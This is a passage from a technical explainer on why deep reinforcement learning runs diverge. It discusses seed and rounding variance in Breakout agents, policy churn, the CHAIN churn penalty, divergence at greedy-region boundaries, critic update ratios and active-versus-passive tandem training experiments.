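The percentages in the table are rough because each group had only five runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a standard deviation measured on five runs is 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value. That gives about 7 to 36 per cent for rounding (measured at 12.41 per cent) and about 26 to 125 per cent for starting weights (measured at 43.61 per cent). Nagarajan and colleagues found that these two groups differed in variance at a significance level of 0.1, which is laxer than the customary 0.05. They found no significant difference between the exploration group and the starting-weights group.

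The order of the other groups is even less certain. Agents that trained on different batches had a smaller final spread than agents that differed only in rounding, although different batches are a far larger perturbation. The order reverses when each agent's best score at any test is compared, with a spread of 21.49 per cent for batches and 6.22 per cent for rounding. Much of the spread for batches comes from a single network that once scored over 200. The sticky-actions row is hard to compare with the rest because that version of the game is harder and its agents had a different exploration schedule and test. The controlled group's mean of 146.7 is one result repeated five times, so its higher mean is not evidence that removing randomness improves play.

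Nagarajan and colleagues also pointed out that the spread within every uncontrolled group grew during training, as expected from a cascade. This is weaker support than it looks, because agents that have hardly learned anything all score close to zero. The spread therefore has to start small, and it can then grow along with the scores whatever the mechanism. The rounding group is better evidence because its runs differed only in rounding, which shows that rounding was enough to separate agents in this game. The experiment did not test whether the loop through the agents' own data was needed for that, because no group had the loop removed.

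### The same sensitivity on fixed data

Tiny perturbations also separate image classifiers, which do not choose their data. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Both networks in a pair used the same random numbers, but Jordan multiplied one randomly chosen weight in one of them by 1.001 at the start. After 128 passes through the training photographs, the two networks gave different answers on 5.14 per cent of the test photographs, compared with 5.19 per cent for pairs with entirely different random seeds. Changing only the first batch of data, or the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect.

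The experiment repeated earlier work by Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen, who had produced the full amount of disagreement by changing one bit in the starting weights. Jordan added that the result depends on the length of training. In short runs, nudged pairs disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5 per cent of photographs and pairs with different seeds on about 8.5 per cent. Longer training closed this gap.

Jordan also varied the sources of randomness one at a time. After 64 passes, varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation in test accuracy of 0.158 percentage points, and varying the weights, the order of the data and the random distortions of the images together gave 0.160. The effects did not add up because each source could bring the spread close to a common ceiling on its own. If game-playing agents have a similar ceiling, the rows of the Breakout table are not shares of a total,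 and removing one source may barely reduce the spread while another remains. A ceiling would also explain how a perturbation as small as rounding could produce a spread in the same range as different exploratory moves.

The timing is not evidence for the data loop either. In the image classifiers of Kwok and colleagues, tiny nudges had lost most of their effect by the time training was half a per cent complete. The Breakout agents separated within tens of thousands of steps out of 20 million, which is also within the first half per cent. The match is loose because the networks and tasks were so different, but the agents may have separated in a phase when any network would have been sensitive.

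Kwok and colleagues also showed that how far apart two networks appear depends on the measure. Besides the loss barrier, they measured the straight-line distance between the networks' weights and the similarity of their internal activity on the same inputs. Distance and barrier rose together in some settings but not in others. Distance can exaggerate the difference between two networks, because reordering a network's neurons changes its list of weights but not what it computes. Two agents may also earn the same game score by playing differently, so comparing scores can hide differences. The Breakout experiment compared groups only by score, so it measured how unequal the runs became in skill but not how much their behaviour differed.

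Kwok and colleagues found pre-trained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, although more pre-training made some language models less stable. Wider or shallower networks were also more stable, as were networks whose step size rose gradually at the start of training. Combining such measures reduced the sensitivity near initialisation but did not eliminate it.

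### Different networks of equal quality

Classifiers that diverge during training usually end up almost equally accurate. Jordan trained 60,000 networks for 64 passes each. The best and worst differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test photographs, mostly because of luck in which photographs the test contained. When Jordan split the test set in half, the quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. The standard deviation in accuracy was about 0.033 points after correcting for this luck. The networks made about the same number of mistakes, but on different photographs.

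The Breakout agents, by contrast, differed in skill. With different starting weights, the standard deviation of their scores was more than 40% of the mean. A feedback loop through the data could plausibly matter most here, because an agent whose play diverges from the others' may never see the positions from which it would have learned to play better.

Large differences in quality can also arise without such a loop. Jordan adapted the larger version of the language model BERT 1,000 times, on the same data, to a small task: judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. The corrected standard deviation was 2.08 points, and some runs scored more than 15 points apart on the test. Networks also differ more on inputs unlike their training data. Across 1,000 classifiers trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, the corrected standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs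 and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. The same may be true of agents whose play takes them into unfamiliar states, and part of the inequality between them would then come from being tested on those states.

### A sensitive environment and a fixed policy

A small difference can also grow between the start and end of a single game, with no learning at all. Suppose that a controller has to keep a simulated pole upright. Left alone, the pole leans 1.1 times as far after each step as before it. The controller pushes back by k times the current lean, so that

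new lean = (1.1 − k) × old lean

With k = 0.11, each step multiplies the lean by 0.99, so a lean of 0.001 degrees shrinks toward zero. With k = 0.09, the factor is 1.01, and the same lean grows to 21 degrees after 1,000 steps. At the start, the two controllers' pushes differ by only 0.00002 degrees. The factor 1.1 − k is the gain per step of an episode with the policy held constant, and is separate from the loop gain of training.

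In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) nudged the state of deterministic simulated control tasks once and then let a trained policy act. They found policies that were chaotic, as measured by the Lyapunov exponent, so a small nudge led to very different later states and rewards. Even policies with dependable total rewards could produce unpredictable movement. Penalising a high exponent during training made the policies more resistant to sensor noise.

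The two pole controllers also show how a tiny change to a policy can have a large effect on its score. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in behaviour cloning, which trains a network on a fixed record of an expert's actions. During training, the error in predicting the expert's next action hardly changed from update to update, but the reward over a long episode swung sharply. They named this gradient variance amplification. The random variation of single training steps does little harm to the prediction of one action, but it compounds when the network acts on the results of its own earlier actions. Averaging the weights over recent updates was surprisingly effective at reducing the swings. Because the training data was fixed, a loop between the network's choices and its data cannot have caused the swings.

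For each of the 100 openings, Nagarajan and colleagues saw the fully controlled Breakout agent's score jump up and down from one test to the next. The agent's policy had certainly changed between tests, because many updates separate them and even one update can change some greedy moves. But the average over all openings moved much less than the individual scores. Part of the final spread between runs may therefore reflect when the experiment stopped, rather than a lasting difference in what the agents had learned. Averaging several late tests of each run would separate these two effects.

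### A hundred runs per setting

*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) describes a more recent experiment with far more runs. The researchers trained 100 agents with different seeds in each of many settings and scored each run by its average reward over all training episodes. They measured spread as the gap between the 95th-percentile and 5th-percentile runs, as a share of the possible range of scores. If those two runs average 900 and 200 on a task with scores from 0 to 1,000, the spread is 70 per cent.

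The largest spread among the supervised networks, which trained on fixed image datasets, was 5 per cent. The reinforcement learners varied considerably more.

| Method | Tasks | Average spread |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 21 simulated control tasks | 29.3% |
| SAC | the same 21 | 19.9% |
| TD-MPC2 | the same 21 | 18.2% |
| TD-MPC | the same 21 | 12.0% |
| Deep Q-network | 5 Atari games | 17.4% |
| Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network | the same 5 | 14.3% |

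Momentary swings in skill cannot explain much of the difference between runs, because each run's number is an average over at least hundreds of episodes. Differences in how soon the runs learned cannot explain all of it either, because the spread for PPO over the last 100,000 steps was 33.4 per cent, slightly more than over the whole of training.

The comparison with supervised learning still does not isolate the effect of the data loop. The runs used different seeds rather than differing by one tiny perturbation, so they may have started far apart. The game-playing agents also faced random environments. And a percentage of a reward range is a different quantity from a percentage of classification accuracy, where most competent networks score near the maximum and have little room to differ.

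All the control methods in the table gather their own data on the same tasks, yet PPO's spread was more than twice that of TD-MPC, which plans ahead with a learned model of its environment. When Tanaka and Mahmood rescaled the signals between the networks' layers, PPO's spread shrank but SAC's mostly stayed the same. So the data-gathering loop does not by itself determine how far runs separate, and design choices inside the learner matter about as much as anything else in these results. The 21 tasks are those on which each method's better runs learned something, since runs that all fail can look deceptively consistent.

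The shape of the spread matters as well as its size. On a task that requires swinging a pendulum upright, about 30 per cent of PPO runs failed, scoring near 0, and the others formed a separate cluster. Early differences that sent runs towards one outcome or the other would produce two clusters, as in the example of the greedy learner that stops choosing A, but a task with an all-or-nothing solution can produce them too. A small sample can miss the failures entirely. If 30 per cent of runs fail, an experiment with five runs has a 17 per cent chance of containing no failures, and its standard deviation would then not reflect the second cluster.

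### Deliberate shocks during training

Changing the random seed changes many things at once, and rounding error is too small to control finely. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead deliberately disturbed training between 20 and 40 per cent of the way through and observed whether it recovered, a method they call perturbation auditing. The disturbances included jumps in the step size, noise in the weights, observations or actions, and altered rewards.

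The clearest result comes from HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run. A single jump in the step size made PPO collapse permanently, while SAC and TD3, two other common methods, kept learning. All three had earned comparable rewards before the jump, so no one could have predicted from the reward curves which one would fail.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that randomness in an agent's policy protects it. SAC fits that idea because its training objective rewards varied actions. TD3 fits less well because its policy has no randomness, only noise added to its actions for exploration. Stored data could also explain the protection. SAC and TD3 keep old data and continue to train on it after a shock. PPO discards its data after each round of updates, so a damaged policy has to learn from the data it collects while damaged. The audit was not designed to decide between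 these explanations.

The audit also covered small language models, which trained on fixed text. For each kind of disturbance, Zhang and colleagues measured how closely the updates from different batches of data agreed in direction. This agreement dropped sharply right after the disturbance, in much the same way across disturbance types and model sizes, but what followed varied widely. They also trained a separate network to summarise the state of a healthy training run, and found that runs that later collapsed had drifted from that summary beforehand. They found this by looking back from known collapses, and do not claim that it predicts failures during a run.

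These shocks are also much larger than a rounding error, so they test whether training can recover from damage, not how small a difference it can amplify. A jump in the step size could ruin PPO's weights directly, or it could damage them slightly and cause the agent to collect bad data, which then ruins them through further training. To tell which happened, one would have to train the damaged network on data collected by an undamaged copy and see whether it recovers.

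## Greedy choices that change after a single update

In the Breakout runs, a rounding difference had to change a greedy choice before the agents' experiences could differ. Ordinary training changes greedy choices very often. Each update trains a deep Q-network on a small batch of past experience, but it also changes the value estimates for states outside the batch, because all states share the same weights. This side effect is called value churn. Where the two best actions have similar estimates, value churn can also change the greedy action, which is called policy churn.

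Policy churn is the change in a run's greedy choices after one update, so it can be high even when two runs are identical and do not diverge. However, high churn means that many choices are close to a tie, and a small perturbation can then make some of them differ between two runs.

### Measuring policy churn

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured the change in a policy at one state as

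W = ½ · Σₐ |π(a) − π′(a)|

where π(a) and π′(a) are the probabilities of action a before and after the update. W is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. If a policy goes from a 70–30 split between two actions to a 50–50 split, W is 0.2. A greedy policy puts all its probability on one action, so W is 1 if the greedy action changes and 0 if it doesn't. The average of W over many states is then the share of states in which the greedy action changed.

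The researchers compared each agent's network with a copy one update older, using states from the agent's stored experience, in 15 Atari games with three runs each. DoubleDQN, a deep Q-network with double estimation, changed its greedy action in about 9 per cent of states per update, although each update trained on only 32 stored transitions. R2D2, a larger agent with a memory in its network and batches 80 times as big, changed its greedy action in about 6 per cent. At 10 per cent per update, ten million updates would change the greedy action in the average state a million times.

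Few specialists expected greedy choices to change this quickly. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of the deep Q-network, how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10 per cent of states. Their answers ranged from 1 to 1,000,000, with a median of 1,000.

In *Pong*, about 5 per cent of greedy actions still changed at each update after the agent's performance had levelled off. An agent can play well despite this churn because many choices make no difference. A falling character may fall in the same way whichever button the agent presses, and going up and then left often leads to the same place as going left and then up. W counts changed choices whether or not they affect the score.

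### How training in one state changes a choice in another

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give a formula for value churn. If the learner trains on action a in state s, its estimate for another pair, action ā in state s̄, changes by

ΔQ(s̄, ā) ≈ α · k · δ, where k = ∇Q(s̄, ā) · ∇Q(s, a)

α is the step size, and δ is the target minus the estimate for the trained pair. The gradient ∇Q lists how much an estimate changes per unit change in each weight. Multiplying the two estimates' gradients entry by entry and adding the products gives the kernel k, which measures how much the estimates depend on the same weights. In a table, different entries share no weights, so k is 0 and there is no churn. In the earlier example with estimates w and 2w, k is 2, so training the first state moves the second state's estimate twice as far as the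 first state's. For a neural network, the formula is an approximation that holds for small steps.

An update changes the greedy choice only if it moves the estimates for two actions by different amounts. Suppose that in an untrained state, moving right leads moving left by 0.02. An update elsewhere has α = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, and its kernel is 0.8 with "left" and 0.3 with "right". The estimate for left rises by 0.04 and that for right by 0.015, so left gains 0.025 on right and becomes the greedy action. With equal kernels, both estimates would have risen by the same amount and the choice would not have changed. With δ = −0.5, right's lead would have grown. The greedy action switches from right to left when α · δ · (k_left − k_right) exceeds the action gap.

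Small errors can cause a lot of churn. If action gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and each update shifts the difference between the two best estimates by 0.018 in a random direction, then 18 per cent of states have a gap small enough for the shift to reverse. Half of the shifts favour the action that is already ahead, so the greedy action changes in 9 per cent of states.

### The causes that Schaul and colleagues tested

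Experiments support the action-gap explanation. When Schaul and colleagues trained agents with Advantage Learning, which widens the gaps by lowering the estimates of actions other than the best one, churn fell substantially.

Redundant actions do not explain most of the churn. Most changes were not swaps between equivalent actions, and giving agents extra redundant actions made little difference. Churn also does not require a loop between choices and data, although it can supply such a loop with changed choices. To test this, the researchers trained DoubleDQN normally for 50 million frames, froze the policy that supplied the data, and continued training. Churn stayed high, even when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the total rewards that the frozen policy had collected.

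In the same series of tests, replacing the deep network with a linear estimator sharply reduced churn, and no other change had a large effect. Experiments in *Catch*, a toy game small enough to solve exactly, also pointed to function approximation as the main factor. Wider and deeper networks churned more.

Schaul and colleagues concluded that churn probably needs both a non-linear network in which any update can affect every state and noisy updates. The noise can come from small batches, large steps, uneven data or moving targets. A network alone does not seem to be enough. When they trained one to recognise handwritten digits, the predicted label for the average image changed only about ten times during training. The comparison is loose, since the two tasks differ in much more than noise.

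### Churn in place of random moves

A change in the greedy action can be useful because it makes the agent try something else. DoubleDQN normally takes a random action 1 per cent of the time. Schaul and colleagues removed these random actions, most of the effect of churn on behaviour, or both. To reduce the effect of churn, they used an old copy of the network to choose actions and refreshed it only every 120,000 frames.

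| Network that chooses the moves | With 1% random moves | Without random moves |
|---|---|---|
| Current network | Normal agent | Good performance in many games |
| Old copy | Sometimes worse | Collapse in most games |

All four versions kept the usual larger share of random moves during the first 2 per cent of training, so the experiment does not show that churn could replace exploration from the start. Acting from an old copy also delays the agent's use of what it has learned, though Schaul and colleagues considered the delay too short to matter.

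Churn explores differently from random moves. A greedy move often undoes the random move before it, whereas a policy changed by churn can stay in place for several moves and produce a consistent detour. Churn also favours actions that the agent already rates almost as highly as the best one. This helps in games where a bad move is fatal, but the agent may get stuck if it rates the way out poorly.

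A greedy learner that gave up on option A after one bad reward may return to it if the estimates for A and B share weights. Training on B then also changes the estimate for A, and may by chance make it the higher of the two again. If so, the learner tries A again and collects the data that correct the error. The same side effect can also make a learner abandon a good option that it had estimated correctly.

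Far less churn would be enough for exploration. Agents kept most of the benefit when the acting copy was refreshed about every 1,000 updates, although more frequent refreshing helped further in some games. Agents with Advantage Learning also trained successfully without random moves, despite their lower churn.

### The chain effect

Churn may also distort later updates. Tang and Berseth traced how this could happen in actor-critic methods, which train two networks. The actor chooses an action, such as how hard a robot's motor should turn, and the critic estimates that action's value. Training shifts the actor's action in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate, and it moves the critic's estimate toward the reward plus the discounted value of the action the actor would take next.

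Value churn can make the actor update in the wrong direction. Suppose the actor currently chooses a motor force of 0.5, which the critic values at 1.00, and the critic values a force of 0.6 at 1.01. The actor's next update would then increase the force. But if training on some other state first lowers the second estimate by 0.02, to 0.99, the update decreases the force instead.

Policy churn, in turn, changes the critic's target. If training on other states switches the actor's choice in the next state from an action with a critic estimate of 1.0 to one with an estimate of 1.2, a discount factor of 0.99 raises the target by 0.198. This happens even though the reward and the critic's estimates have not changed. Training the critic on the new target produces more value churn, which causes more policy churn. Tang and Berseth call this cycle the chain effect.

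They derived the kernel formula, which connects an update to churn, and similar small-step formulas, which connect churn to the actor's direction and the critic's target. They also split the second of two consecutive updates into the update that would have happened without churn and the extra terms that churn adds. They argued, but did not prove, that these extra terms accumulate and can amplify each other throughout training, and they left a long-run theory to future work. The derivation shows that an error passes around the loop, but not that the loop gain is above 1.

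The extra terms are not necessarily harmful either. Tang and Berseth measure them against a hypothetical network whose outputs change only on the inputs in its training batch, and such a network could not generalise. In their experiments, policy churn tended to raise the critic's estimate of the actor's choices in states outside the batch, which may be useful learning. They cautioned that this improvement could be illusory because the critic churns too.

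Their measurements are consistent with amplification but do not establish it. In a simplified version of Breakout, both the change in values and the share of greedy actions that changed grew with the number of updates between two snapshots of the network. Independent random changes would also add up this way.

### Training a network to churn less

Tang and Berseth's remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch of stored experiences at each update and penalises changes in the network's outputs on that batch. For a value network, the penalty is the average squared difference between the current outputs and those of one update earlier. A similar penalty applies to policies. CHAIN penalises the change that the previous update made because the network after the coming update doesn't exist yet.

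In the simplified *Breakout*, CHAIN clearly reduced both value churn and the share of greedy actions that changed. Across a set of similarly simplified Atari games, DoubleDQN with CHAIN learned faster and scored higher, with the clearest gains in *Asterix* and *Seaquest*.

CHAIN also helped PPO, which is designed to keep each update small by limiting how far an action's probability can move, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. PPO applies this limit only to the states in its batch, so churn can change probabilities by more than that in other states. The benefit was large in networks four or eight times their usual size, which churn more. The table gives average returns (total reward per episode) over six runs, without and with CHAIN, on three simulated walking tasks.

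| Network size | Ant | Humanoid | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times wider | 3,014 → 4,917 | 2,998 → 4,831 | 3,795 → 4,668 |
| 4 times deeper | 2,778 → 3,760 | 3,489 → 4,091 | 2,846 → 3,243 |
| 8 times wider | 4,236 → 5,593 | 3,198 → 5,246 | 4,335 → 5,161 |
| 8 times deeper | 3,364 → 4,279 | 2,781 → 4,434 | 3,058 → 3,324 |

The gains range from 9 to 64 per cent. Reducing the step size also helped large networks, but CHAIN improved results at both the original and reduced step sizes, so its benefit probably doesn't come only from slower learning.

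These gains are weaker evidence for the chain effect itself, because reducing churn can evidently help even without a loop between the actor and the critic. Tang and Berseth also tested CHAIN on IQL, a method that learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and trains its value networks without using the actor's choices. Policy churn therefore cannot affect the value target, which breaks the chain. CHAIN still raised the mean score in five of six maze tasks, whether it penalised policy churn or value churn. The value penalty raised the score from 54 to 72 in one task and lowered the score from 74 to 67 in another.

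Penalising policy churn often improved returns in two actor-critic methods that gathered their own data, while penalising value churn helped only slightly. Tang and Berseth suggest that penalising policy churn helped more because the policy acts directly on the environment and because the critic's target network already reduces value churn.

### A boundary between two directions of learning

Most changes in the greedy action do little harm, but some send learning towards a different outcome. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, built an example small enough to work out by hand. It has two states with two actions each, a and b. The learner computes all four value estimates from two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and can represent the correct values exactly with the weights (1, 0). It uses Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.9 and picks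 a random action 5 per cent of the time.

In state 2, the estimates are

for action a: 1.912θ₁ + 1.679θ₂

for action b: 1.560θ₁ − 0.168θ₂

In state 2, actions a and b have equal estimated values on the line θ₂ = −0.191θ₁. Action a is greedy above the line and b is greedy below it. A second line separates the weights that make a greedy in state 1 from those that make b greedy. The two lines divide the plane of weights into four greedy regions, one for each greedy policy. The best policy takes b in state 1 and a in state 2, and collects a reward of about 0.22 per step. Taking b in both states loses about 0.02 per step.

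Consider two runs with θ₁ = 0.5, one with θ₂ just above the line, at −0.095, and the other with θ₂ just below it. Both take b in state 1 when they act greedily. Their value estimates and the errors between targets and estimates are nearly identical, but the runs differ in how often they train on each action.

| State and action | Target minus estimate | Share of updates above the line | Share of updates below the line |
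|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, a | −0.07 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| State 1, b | +0.21 | 46.0% | 32.5% |
| State 2, a | +0.03 | 51.5% | 1.7% |
| State 2, b | −0.28 | 1.3% | 65.0% |

The average update is the sum of the errors, each multiplied by its share of the data and by the features of its state and action. Above the line, it moves the weights in the direction (+0.27, −0.04). Below the line, the direction is (−0.11, −0.01), mainly because the learner trains more often there on the negative error for b in state 2. Both directions lead away from the line. If each run follows its average update, the upper one reaches the correct weights, (1, 0), and the lower one settles at about (0.23, −0.59), with the inferior policy.

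This is direction-driven divergence. Within either region, the average update would bring two runs closer together, so small errors shrink there. The runs separate only because an arbitrarily small difference put them on opposite sides of the line between the regions.

Exploration does not correct the mistake. The lower run's final weights give a in state 2 an estimated value of −0.55, although the correct value is 1.91. The run still tries a in 1.7 per cent of updates, and each time the target is about 1 higher than the estimate. But the more frequent updates for other actions pull the same two weights back. A separate entry for each state and action would avoid this problem, and Gopalan and Thoppe prove that their version of Q-learning then converges, like the standard one.

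They also ran a small variant of the deep Q-network on this example, with a linear estimator in place of the neural network. Three runs started with the same weights, close to the best policy, and differed only in their random samples. One reached the correct weights, one settled on an inferior policy, and one kept switching between two inferior policies. The switching happens at a boundary where the average update on each side pushes the weights towards the other. The weights settle on the boundary, but tiny movements across it keep changing the greedy action, so the value estimates can converge even though the policy keeps switching.

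In another example, every run reached the worst of the four possible policies. Comparing the runs would show no divergence, so agreement between runs does not guarantee that the loop works well.

The proofs cover linear estimators, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to deep networks. Schaul and colleagues also describe churn as movement between greedy regions, but they doubt that a cycle between policies explains it, because such cycles arise when an estimator cannot represent the values it needs, and larger networks, which can represent more, churned more. They think instead that many neighbouring regions contain policies of equal quality.

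### A critic that keeps up with its actor

In an actor-critic method, the designer can weaken the link between value errors and choices by letting the critic learn faster than the actor. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) points out that one small update to a policy can change its return dramatically in simulated control tasks, while a critic's training is usually more stable because it only fits values to targets.

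*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when a robot that learned in simulation continues learning in the real world. If the actor and the data stayed fixed, the critic's weights would settle at some point, and the tracking error e is the distance between the current weights and that settling point. This error jumps when the robot leaves the simulator, because the same actions now have different results. The actor then favours actions that the critic overrates, and the new data move the settling point again.

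Suppose that each critic step multiplies the tracking error by at most q, which is below 1. If the critic takes M steps before each actor update, the remaining error is at most qᴹ · e. It shifts the actor's update, relative to the update that a settled critic would have produced, by at most

β · C · qᴹ · e

where β is the actor's step size and C measures how strongly the critic's weights affect the actor's update. With q = 0.9, one critic step leaves 90 per cent of the error and 20 steps leave 12 per cent.

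The shifted actor also moves the critic's settling point. Let κ be the size of that movement per unit of error remaining in the critic. With M critic steps per actor update, one cycle has a loop gain of at most qᴹ(1 + κ). If q is 0.9 and κ is 0.5, this limit is 1.35 with one critic step, 0.98 with four, and 0.18 with twenty. Since κ is proportional to the actor's step size, making that step ten times smaller lowers κ to 0.05 and the limit with one critic step to 0.945. However, it also makes the actor's useful changes ten times smaller.

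These formulas assume small errors and a fixed set of data between episodes. According to As and colleagues, critic errors, policy changes and new data can also reinforce one another from one episode to the next, but their bound covers only a single actor update. Taking more critic steps per actor update is different from making more updates per new observation, and the latter can make approximation errors worse.

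They tested the idea on a robot arm that lifts a cube, a four-legged walking robot and a small race car, with three runs per setting. The standard version, which updated the actor after every critic step and used the same step size for both networks, was unstable and failed to improve on any of the robots. The modified version updated the actor once every 20 critic steps, with a smaller step size, and improved on all three. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the experiment does not show how much each contributed. In simulations with altered physics, learning also became more stable as they raised the number of critic steps per actor update from 1 to 20 and reduced the step size.

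*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) reports a similar example outside robotics, in a toy navigation task called *Four Rooms*. Value churn made PPO's critic overestimate the value of positions along one wall. The policy became much worse there, then appeared to recover because it learned to avoid the area, which was not the best solution. A variant that evaluated each policy for longer before changing it still produced some overestimates, but they were less widespread and faded sooner, and the agent found the optimal route.

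## An active learner and a passive copy trained on the same data

A learner that chooses its own data can preserve its errors. In *Four Rooms*, PPO avoided the places it had overrated, so it rarely saw the data that would have corrected its estimates. Choosing can also correct an error, as when the learner that overrated option A kept choosing it and so kept collecting data about it. One way to see the effect of choosing is to let one agent choose the data and train a second agent on exactly the same data.

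### The tandem experiment

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) compared an active agent with a passive one trained on the same data. The active agent, a DoubleDQN, played an Atari game for 200 million steps and learned from its stored experience. The passive agent had the same architecture and loss and trained on the same batches in the same order, but it started from different random weights. It played only in tests, and data from those tests was not used for training.

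The design follows a 1963 psychology experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who linked two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one steered. Only the animal that steered developed adequate vision.

The passive agent generally failed to learn from the same data that the active agent learned from, which Ostrovski and colleagues call the tandem effect. They found it across 57 Atari games, in simple control tasks and with the larger agent R2D2. They show the gap in score as learning curves for each game and give no overall figure. After 100 million steps, the two networks' greedy actions differed, on average, in more than 75 per cent of the states in the active agent's data. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and the overestimates kept growing.

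The 75 per cent includes choices that don't affect the score. Still, like the image classifiers, the two networks diverged while training on identical data. Here, though, the agent that chose its own data was the one that learned to play.

Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to actions that are rare in the active agent's data. Suppose a game has four actions and the active agent moves at random 1 per cent of the time. In any given state, each action other than the one the agent ranks highest then makes up only 0.25 per cent of the data. If the passive network slightly overestimates one of these rare actions and ranks it first, it will take that action whenever it reaches the state in testing, despite having few examples of where the action leads. An active agent with the same overestimate would take the action on its next visit and learn the result. Consistent with this account,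 the two networks' estimates tended to be similar for the actions the active agent usually took and less closely related for the others.

### A trained copy that gets worse

In a second version, the forked tandem, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent for 25, 50 or 100 million steps and made an exact copy of it to serve as the passive agent. They then froze the original, which kept playing but no longer learned, and trained the copy on the original's games.

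The passive copy's scores fell rapidly in all but the easiest games, even though these conditions should have been favourable. It started with a good policy, and at first the data came from that same policy.

The two networks were identical at the fork, so the collapse did not grow from a small initial difference and is not cascade amplification in the strict sense. Each update changed the copy's estimates, including those for rare actions, and moved its policy away from the one producing the data. That policy change did not affect which data were collected, so the data contained little about the copy's new choices.

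Freezing the memory of past play as well gave the copy a fixed set of experiences from many earlier policies to train on. This slowed the collapse but did not prevent it.

### Bootstrapping, coverage and shared weights

Bootstrapping was an obvious possible cause of the passive agent's failure, because an overestimate for one state can enter the targets for other states. To test this, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network on the active network's targets, which were good enough for the active agent to learn from. The passive network stopped overestimating relative to the active one, but its scores improved only a little, and it still failed in all but the easiest games.

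Two other tests of the forked version removed the maximum from the targets. One used SARSA, which bootstraps from the action taken next instead of the highest-valued one. The other did not bootstrap and trained the copy to predict the total reward that the frozen agent went on to collect. The copy learned to predict these rewards well, but its scores still collapsed. Its average error was small because the data consisted mostly of the frozen agent's usual actions, but overestimating even one unusual action can make a greedy policy choose badly.

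Bootstrapping therefore amplified the overestimates but did not cause the failure. This separates the tandem effect from the deadly triad, which requires bootstrapping.

The remaining tests varied the data and the network.

| Change | Effect on the passive agent's shortfall |
|---|---|
| More random moves by the active agent | Smaller |
| Sticky actions in the game | No substantial change |
| Memory two or four times as large for the passive agent | Somewhat smaller, mostly delayed |
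| More passive updates on the same data | Larger |
| Wider networks | Smaller |
| Deeper networks | Larger |
| Passive agent trains only the last layer and shares the rest | None |

Random moves by the agent add examples of rare actions. Sticky actions make the game less predictable but only repeat an action the agent has already chosen, so they add few such examples. This difference supports the coverage explanation. Extra updates hurt the passive agent, so its poor performance was not due to too little training.

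The last row suggests that the network contributes to the gap. The passive agent played better when it trained fewer layers for itself, and it matched the active agent when it trained only the last layer. Ostrovski and colleagues infer that the freely trained layers generalise wrongly from common actions to rare ones, but they did not measure this directly. They tested width and depth on small control tasks, where the effect of depth has no settled explanation.

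Ostrovski and colleagues tentatively conjectured from these results that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data. That goes well beyond their evidence, most of which comes from four Atari games and one type of agent. Other researchers had already trained strong agents on fixed records of Atari play. Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that those records worked because they held 200 million transitions, compared with one million in the standard tandem memory, but they tested memories of only up to four million.

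### What an agent's own data correct

If the passive agent fails because it never sees the results of its own mistakes, a small amount of its own experience should help. Ostrovski and colleagues let both agents play, stored their experience separately, and trained the passive agent on a mixture of the two. The gap between the agents shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of the passive agent's training data was its own, and disappeared when half was.

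The four-action example shows why a small share can be enough. If a tenth of the data for a state comes from the passive agent's own play, the action it overrates makes up about 10 per cent of the examples for that state instead of 0.25 per cent. The mixed data is also more varied, which could help by itself. But a larger memory also added variety and helped much less, so the source of the data probably matters.

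Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) had named this effect corrective feedback a year earlier in *DisCor*. It works when a task ends after one choice, as with options A and B, because the target is then the reward itself. A greedy learner first corrects the errors that most harm its choices, but it still needs exploration to correct underestimates, as in the hot stove effect.

Kumar and colleagues argued that this correction can fail in longer tasks, even when an agent collects all its own data. With bootstrapping, an agent that visits a state observes the next reward but only estimates the value of what follows. If that estimate is wrong, the target is wrong, and further visits only train the agent to match the wrong target more closely. The error has to be corrected at the state where it began, which the agent may seldom visit.

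Their example is a tree with a root, two states below it and four leaves. The agent moves left or right and receives a reward when it leaves a leaf. Every episode passes through the root, but if the agent chooses left and right equally often, it reaches any particular leaf in only one episode out of four. Only the leaves are certain to have correct targets, because no states follow them.

If the estimator stored a separate value for each state, visiting a state less often would only slow learning. In the example, however, the estimator treats some states as similar, so an update at one changes the others. Suppose the estimates for the root and one leaf are both too high, and wrong targets push the root's estimate up further. Suppose also that each update at the root raises the leaf's estimate by 0.1, while each update at the leaf lowers it by 0.3. Over four episodes, four root updates raise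 the leaf's estimate by 0.4 and one leaf update lowers it by 0.3, so the leaf's error grows by 0.1. If both states received the same number of updates, the error would shrink.

Updating the leaves first, then the middle states, then the root avoids most of the problem, because each level learns from targets that are already correct.

### Evidence that the correction can fail

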